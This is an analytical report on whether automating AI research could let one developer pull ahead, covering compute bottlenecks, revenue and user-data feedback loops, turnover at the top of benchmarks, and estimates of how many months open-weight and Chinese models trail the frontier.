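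OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

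Favaro and Clark (2026) report that the number of lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged each day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since a model can raise the count by writing longer programs without any new ideas. Favaro and Clark's comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring research skill. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

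METR has tested agents on a real optimisation problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each additional 1% of speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that spending more on running agents adds little to research at present. The result comes from a single run on one problem, and a newer model might get further before it stalls.

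None of these figures measures how much research effort increases per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their labs, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measured how well additional research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a laboratory changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is above 1, a large number of automated researchers can need fewer experiments because they design better ones. If it is below 1, the fixed supply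 of chips limits progress. An intelligence explosion from software alone would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a human team of constant size would also make faster and faster progress, which they consider implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, which made near-frontier experiments more expensive. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding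 researchers without adding experiments produces no additional progress.

Neither estimate is reliable. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The categories may not match exactly, but a difference that large suggests the original ratio is unreliable.

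Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson (2025), accepts that limited compute and training runs lasting months would slow progress. It argues that experiments and training runs could both keep getting faster, because better algorithms have reduced the compute they need in the past. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. It fails if useful experiments must be near the frontier, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the developer train a frontier model twice as large in effective terms. As Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of frontier experiments the developer can run then stays the same.

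The key question is how much a researcher can learn from small experiments. A researcher who can predict a frontier result from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but if AI researchers keep getting better at it, the limit on experiments loosens as the models improve.

Better algorithms may need more compute to deliver their full gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. These components accounted for less than a factor of ten, and other known innovations for less than another ten. At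 small scale, the combined gain was therefore less than a factor of 100, under 1 per cent of the estimate.

Most of the gains the researchers could account for came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which modern language models use. The transformer needed about one eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. This change and a better rule for balancing model size and data explain 88 per cent of the gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their test models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figure for large models is extrapolated from much smaller ones.

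If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a laboratory with fixed compute would get less from automated research than the historical record implies. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that help most at large scale because they kept buying more chips and so had reason to look for them. Researchers with a fixed supply might look for methods that suit it, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. Either way, the finding matters for a contest because such algorithms are more useful to the actor with the most chips, and a smaller follower that copies them gets only part of the benefit.

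### The case that the loop can sustain itself

Eth and Davidson start from the point when AI can do all AI research. They expect that it would soon be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. From past progress in several areas of computing, they estimate that software improves faster than research effort grows, which means a return to research above 1. With AI doing all the research, that return would be enough for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

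Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model how research in one field affects research in others and how higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this conclusion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation assumes fully automated software research, far above Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent.

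Growth models usually assume that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that implausible, since extra researchers speed progress only if there are useful tasks they can do at the same time. The article still describes a technological explosion as probable once AI automates research and development.

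Tadepalli objects to the related assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI must improve at once in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold back the whole process. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks and has no more AI labour than before.

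Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. Based on his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for humans. On these figures, capability grows about three and a half times as fast as the feedback loop requires.

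Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI at a given standard grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research inputs grow about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research inputs therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling the loop needs. His plausible range runs from far below that threshold to well above it.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, the loop sustained itself in 49 per cent of the draws. This figure reflects how widely the published estimates vary, especially those of efficiency, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did so in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

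This does not contradict the finding that the loop is now too weak, because Tadepalli asks where it would end up as AI takes over more tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong it is today. Tadepalli also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments and training runs, where Whitfill and Wu, and Gundlach and colleagues, find possible limits. A fuller model might therefore be less favourable to acceleration than his near-even result.

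### What a short burst leaves behind

An acceleration may start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others. If half the cost of training comes from a step that AI cannot improve, making the other half free only doubles overall efficiency. Acceleration could also be limited to software and other work that is easy to check, in which case a leader might have much better AI researchers without a similar advantage in manufacturing or war. How long an acceleration lasts also depends on how far software is from its limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes this distance in its model.

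In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev simulates a burst of AI self-improvement that ends as research gets harder. Without feedback, the simulated developer reaches what he calls artificial general intelligence after 24 years. With a modest burst that ends well before the developer reaches that level, it takes about 13 years, and reaching a much higher level takes 25 years instead of 96. Burtsev writes that a brief burst can leave "a durable capability lead", but this lead is over the same developer without feedback, and he chose the parameters for illustration. His closed-laboratory scenario compares several developers whose capabilities gradually diverge, but he gives the leading one the strongest internal feedback from the start.

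A leader's gain from a burst of faster growth is temporary if its rivals later go through the same burst. Suppose a leader is one year ahead of three equal followers, and every actor's capacity doubles each year, except between the levels of 8 and 512, where AI research makes it grow eightfold a year. Before the burst, the leader has twice the capacity of each follower, so the three together outweigh it. Once the leader enters the burst, its capacity rises to eight times each follower's over the first year, stays at that ratio through the second, and falls back to twice theirs over the third, as the followers finish their own burst. The leader outweighs all three combined for about two years and five months.

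If followers can repeat the burst, the leader has to use its superiority before they catch up, as it does when growth hits a ceiling. They might be unable to repeat it if the new algorithms need more chips than they have, or if their development cycles are slower. In Burtsev's model, once research is fast, the speed of amplification depends mainly on how long each improvement takes to make research better. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement, the effect can double at best every ten months with a six-month cycle and every 21 months with a one-year cycle.

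### Rivals that use the same model

As in Whitfill's GPT-8 example, a company that sells access to its best model also sells research help to its competitors.

Extending the calculation of Cunningham and colleagues to two developers shows that the leader's advantage depends on whether the follower can use the leader's model. Suppose the leader always has twice the follower's staff and chips, and the return to research is 1. If both use the leader's model for research, AI multiplies their efforts equally. The leader makes more discoveries, but each new one is harder for it to find than for the follower, so its algorithmic efficiency settles at twice the follower's, however strong the feedback loop is. If each can use only its own model, the loop increases the leader's advantage beyond that.

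| Strength of the loop (product of the three elasticities) | Leader's long-run advantage if both use the leader's model | Leader's long-run advantage if each uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.8 | 2 times | 32 times |
| 1 or more | 2 times | no limit |

If rivals have equal access to the AI systems that speed up research, even a self-sustaining loop does not let the leader keep pulling ahead, because it speeds up everyone and the lead returns to the difference in staff and chips. If rivals lack access, a loop still well below the self-sustaining threshold turns a twofold advantage in inputs into an almost sixfold advantage in algorithms.

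Access to the best models is rarely equal, because a developer can use a new model internally before selling it. If the leader's internal model is five ECI points better than the one its rivals can buy, the calibration implies that the leader gets about 1.5 times as much research effort from the same staff and chips, or twice as much at the threshold rate of 15 per cent per point. A follower might compensate by running more copies of the weaker model, but would need 2 to 4.5 times as much compute, based on the older estimates of how quantity substitutes for quality. This assumes that the weaker model can do the work at all. According to Tadepalli, no number of copies can complete a task beyond the model's ability.

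## Revenue, computing power and user data as compounding advantages

Besides doing research, a company with the best model could enlarge its lead by selling more of it, spending the proceeds on chips and learning from its users. Cunningham and colleagues call these economic feedback loops and expect them to run more slowly than the research loop. A company has to win customers and wait for data centres before it can turn any of the money into a better model.

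### Revenue

A more capable model attracts new customers and gives existing ones more uses for it. The company spends the extra revenue on compute, which it uses to train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies of its AI researchers. This makes the next model better, and the cycle repeats. In Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, output can represent either national income or a single AI company's revenue, and they regard the company version of the cycle as already under way.

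With staff numbers fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates in their model when

L + r(t + d) + ra(e + k) > 1.

L is the strength of the research loop, and the other letters are elasticities:

- r is the response of revenue to capability
- t and d are the responses of capability to training compute and to data
- a is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency
- e and k are the long-run responses of algorithmic efficiency to the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers

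The formula assumes that a company's purchases of compute and data grow in proportion to its revenue. The term r(t + d) involves no research. If it were above 1, a company whose algorithms never improved could still accelerate by selling its models and buying more chips and data. The last term covers revenue that pays for research.

Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the economic terms, but their calibration of the research loop allows a rough estimate. In that calibration, doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so a and t both equal 1 if we measure capability by the training compute needed to match it. L is a little under 0.6. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and we leave data out, the condition holds when revenue rises by about 20 per cent for every 4.5 points. With the weaker research loop that METR's survey implies, revenue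 would have to rise by about 40 per cent.

Actual revenue has grown at least that fast. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, or about 40 per cent growth for every 4.5-point rise in the best score. Anthropic's grew twelvefold, more than doubling for every 4.5 points.

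Taken literally, these figures put Anthropic well above the threshold and OpenAI at or above it. They probably overstate the strength of the loop, because they are based on the assumption that capability caused all the growth. Many businesses were buying AI tools for the first time, and some customers may have moved from one company to the other. The index has also climbed at a steady rate over two years of rapid revenue growth, whereas a self-sustaining loop should make it accelerate. Slow data centre construction might be hiding an acceleration, but the index so far can be explained without one.

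Newer models don't always bring in more money. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026. Its next major release, GPT-6.2, had a mixed reception, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualised revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

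### Investors as a substitute for revenue

The revenue loop favours the leader only if followers lack other sources of money. OpenAI and Anthropic are a good test of this because they have similar ambitions but very different finances.

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its initial public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the third-quarter results are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and its results reach the public through leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts as the press reported them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed source for the third quarter of 2026 and warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Reuters could not verify the November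 figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating costs, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | about $21 billion |
| Share of those costs covered by revenue | 97 per cent | 48 per cent |
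| Latest annualised revenue | about $68 billion (third quarter times four) | $50 billion (November) |
| Computing commitments to about 2030 | about $450 billion | about $750 billion |

Until recently, investors paid for most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending. The yearly accounts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) imply that revenue covered 11 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 per cent of its costs in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered 96 per cent of its costs, while investors still pay for about half of OpenAI's operations.

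In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was $7 billion lower than Anthropic's, and it spent about $3 billion more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's operating loss as $10.9 billion. OpenAI says it ended the quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover losses of that size for about three years. A company with less revenue can therefore outspend a competitor with more, for as long as investors expect it to catch up.

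Their patience depends partly on revenue. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was asking for. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling about 5.8 per cent of itself, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That sum would cover more than a year of costs at the third-quarter rate. Capital markets can widen a lead, but they can also fund the companies trying to catch up. Other contenders can borrow against their existing businesses. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in new equity and that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had signed a $40 billion lease for chips and servers.

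Growth financed by future revenue can also reverse. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70 per cent of the value of its largest infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company that buys capacity for tenfold yearly growth and gets fivefold growth goes bankrupt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would grow a little under fivefold in a year. Anthropic has not said what growth its contracts assume,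 and its large reserves would give it time to adjust.

Some of the leader's income also goes to its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The same three companies rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and all three build or sell models that compete with Claude. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, so they can profit from its success while still funding their own models.

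### Computing power

Any number of developers can use an algorithm at once, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a chip can do only one user's work at a time. To copy the chip, a rival would need the machines that make it, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of those. Learning how a leading chip works therefore gives a follower very little computing power, so the spread of knowledge erodes a lead in compute less directly than it erodes any other advantage.

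Compute also brings in money immediately, because a developer needs chips to serve its customers. In a filing quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic describes a market in which "customer demand exceeds available compute". A leader in that position could increase sales by adding chips, without waiting for a better model.

The same shortage weakens the revenue loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Its revenue per dollar of computing cost rose from about 0.7 at the end of 2025 to 2.1 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 1.7. When supply is short, some of a leader's extra spending goes into higher prices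 for the owners of data centres, who may be its rivals.

Long contracts give an early buyer an advantage because they are cheaper and reserve capacity for years. A late follower may find that the leader has already reserved the chips the follower needs. But OpenAI has committed to more computing than Anthropic over roughly the same period, although OpenAI's revenue is lower. The size of a company's contracts depends as much on how far ahead it is willing to commit as on how much it sells.

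A stock of chips also loses its relative value quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips, presumably measured by computing power, grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the stock at any time is less than a year old. A follower that owned no chips today but bought half of the new ones over the next year would hold about 35 per cent of the total at the end of it. A leader has to keep buying the largest share of new chips to stay ahead, so its advantage in compute depends on its supply of money. By contrast, a country that holds most of the land keeps it without buying more.

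The gap between the United States and China is much larger than the gaps between American companies. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The United States also makes about 50 times as much new AI computing power, so if each country used only its own chips, the 16-fold gap would grow towards 50-fold. China slows this by buying American chips and renting them abroad, despite export controls, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

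The effect of a sixteenfold advantage in computing power depends on how it is used. If it all went into training, the four doublings would add about 18 ECI points, or some fifteen months of progress at the present rate. (80,000 Hours reports a similar estimate, about thirteen months, from researchers who considered computing power alone.) The same chips could instead run sixteen times as many copies of equally good AI systems, which would keep the full sixteenfold advantage for research or production that many copies can share. In either case the advantage belongs to a whole country, and several competing companies divide it between them.

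### Learning from users

A company that serves more people also sees more of what they ask for and where its model fails. If it can train on this information, a larger user base leads to a better product, which attracts more users.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish two kinds of learning. In *across-user learning* a firm pools data from all its customers and improves the product for everyone. In *within-user learning* the product improves for each customer the longer they use it, as when an AI assistant remembers a user's projects. Such memory protects revenue by making customers reluctant to leave, but it doesn't make the underlying model more capable. Hagiu and Wright find that the size of a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how much data each firm starts with and what customers expect.

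In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) model two firms that repeatedly choose how much to invest in quality. User data lowers the cost of raising quality, so the firm with more users can match any improvement by its rival at lower cost. The smaller firm anticipates this and stops trying to improve. Under very mild conditions, the market tips towards monopoly, and the dominant firm then has little reason to innovate because nobody is threatening it. Such a leader might keep its customers for a long time while its technology stagnates, which is a different danger from a leader that pulls away faster and faster. The paper also shows that the market need not tip if competitors share their user data.

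The advantage from pooled data usually shrinks as data accumulates. Suppose a model's error falls with the square root of the number of examples it has seen, as statistical errors often do, and the leader has ten times as many users as its follower, and so ten times as many examples. With 1,000 examples against 100, the leader's error is about 3 per cent and the follower's 10 per cent, a difference users would notice. With ten million against one million, the errors are 0.03 and 0.1 per cent. The leader still makes about a third as many mistakes, but hardly anyone will choose a product for that reason. The advantage lasts longer where tasks are rare or varied, or where they change so fast that old data loses its value.

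The available evidence doesn't show how much user data improves frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues list the effect of data on capability among the quantities researchers still need to estimate. They cite work suggesting that a lack of good data could limit capabilities, and other work finding that most algorithmic progress lets developers achieve more with the same data. Developers also can't train on all their users' data, because business customers, who are Anthropic's main source of growth, often forbid it.

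Having more users does not seem to be decisive on its own. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and that they make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion users a week. ByteDance's chatbot has 380 million a month. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue with tools for programmers. The kind of data may explain this better than the amount. When a user asks for a program, the code either runs or fails, which gives the AI developer a clearer signal than most conversations do. That would favour the company with the most programmers among its users, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect. Rivals can also obtain useful conversations without having users of their own, by distilling a stronger model.

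### Turnover at the top

If one of these loops had already given a single company a growing advantage, that company should keep setting the record on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until about mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

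Those 17 changes are changes of model, and some were between models from the same company, so companies stay in front for longer than their models do. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All but the Gemini model are OpenAI's, so these four changes of model include only two changes of company. OpenAI led for six and a half months with o1-mini and o1, lost the lead to Google at the end of March 2025 and regained it sixteen days later.

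Some of the changes of leader may be measurement errors. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in seven weeks, which is worth roughly a third more training compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is more than four points wide, and it overlaps the intervals of both o1 and o3. The index often cannot show which of two leading models is better, so the frontrunner's usual margin is small whichever company holds it. These counts include only models that companies have made available for testing, so they would miss a developer with a much better internal model.

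The lead in revenue has also changed. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic and had a much larger audience, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. OpenAI's larger sales and audience did not protect its lead. Competition also passes part of the gains to customers. Anthropic reported that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

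New companies may still find it hard to enter the market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find fierce competition among the leading developers but also strong economies of scale and scope. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which a company with more customers can spread further. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition could weaken if the market tips towards one company, or if firms combine control of the models with control of chips, cloud services or the products built on top.

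The cost of entry has risen quickly. According to its accounts, Anthropic's operating costs were about $3.4 billion in all of 2024 and $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a twentyfold increase in the yearly rate. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away. At third-quarter rates, all six would earn less than $3 billion a quarter, about a sixth of Anthropic's costs.

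The leading company can therefore change even as the number of contenders shrinks. This makes the United States, which hosts most of them, more likely than any single company to be the leader that could outgrow any coalition. Its government would have to get companies that compete for the same customers and chips to work together. However, a developer willing to match the frontier some months later can spend far less than one trying to set it.

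## How far followers trail the frontier

Several groups have published estimates since 2025 of how far followers trail the frontier, ranging from about two months to ten. Some of the spread reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from how each group measured the gap.

### Measuring a gap in months

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find when a frontier model first matched the score of the follower's best model on a set of tests. Raschka (2026) applied this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scores 337 on the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better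 open-weight model had appeared.

The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases something better. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind on its release day. The lag then swings between two months and six, and averages four. One report could correctly put the lag at two months, measured on release day, and another at four, the average. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release day, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

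This method measures the calendar lag, which equals the time lead only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. A follower that is six months behind and advances at half the leader's speed needs twelve months to reach today's frontier.

Nobody can yet measure how many months followers trail the newest frontier models, because no follower has matched them. If researchers dated each gap by the frontier model's release, they would have to leave out the gaps that are still open, and recent gaps would look too short. They therefore tend to date a gap by the follower's release. For example, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview appeared, and that gap is dated to January 2025, when R1 came out.

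### Points, percentages and months

On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 led in December with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 per cent lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares the same two models on another Artificial Analysis index, where they score 65 and 47, a gap of 28 per cent. The two comparisons were made at about the same time.

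The percentage gap between two models depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, which has no meaningful zero, OpenAI's GPT-4 (126 points, March 2023) is only 21 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro (159 points, April 2026), despite three years of rapid progress between them. Raw test scores start at zero, but they have a ceiling, and gaps shrink as models approach it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids the ceiling by borrowing a method from school examinations. It assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

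p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On a rescaled version of θ, CAISI (2026) scored the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, at 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8 per cent of the time, and if DeepSeek's model solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61 per cent of the time. The actual scores follow this pattern. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent, while on a test of translating software between programming languages DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

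The smallest reported gap is 3 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by that much on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The benchmark's maximum score does little to explain why the gap is so small, because it remains small when the scores are converted to odds, at a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. The result reflects DeepSeek's unusually strong performance on LiveBench more than the performance of Chinese models in general. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese.

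A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it can jump when scores barely move. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94 on the ECI, just below GPT-5 at 150.00. Its lag, counted from GPT-5's release, was eight months. If it had scored 150.1, the lag would have been counted from the next model to set a record and could have been up to three months shorter.

Point gaps also change when researchers re-estimate an index. Epoch AI's October 2025 table put OpenAI's o3 about six points behind GPT-5, while its May 2026 table put the two models less than three points apart.

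### What the measurements find

Epoch AI's method allows for uncertainty in the scores. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model in the May table, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. For each day, the method takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. It re-estimates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the older frontier model in at least 5 per cent of them.

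Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about seven points, from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months, or eight points, from January to late May 2026. The recent lag would be six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the frontier model's. That stricter figure fits the gap in points better, because eight points is almost seven months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

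CAISI found a longer lag for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

Governments have paid particular attention to the lag in hacking, because it is the time defenders have before anyone can download today's best attack capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 narrow tasks and on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a long attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

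AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the narrow tasks and almost seven months older on the ranges. (A closed model's developer sells access but keeps the parameters private.) AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long tasks. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model at the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which trailed by six to seven months on a cyber version of the ECI. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

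In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras because they thought no single set of benchmarks could compare models from all of them. For each era, they averaged scores on benchmarks that were important at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model. Open-weight models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024. In the present era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

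The table combines these results with a comparison of models by country. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the frontier, many benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
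| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subject areas | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time for open-weight models to match the first agents | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
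| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Chinese with American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, one general index | 3 months (2 on release day) |

### Why the results disagree

Four evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave four different lags, so differences between models cannot explain the disagreement.

| Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
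|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| AISI's cyber range | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

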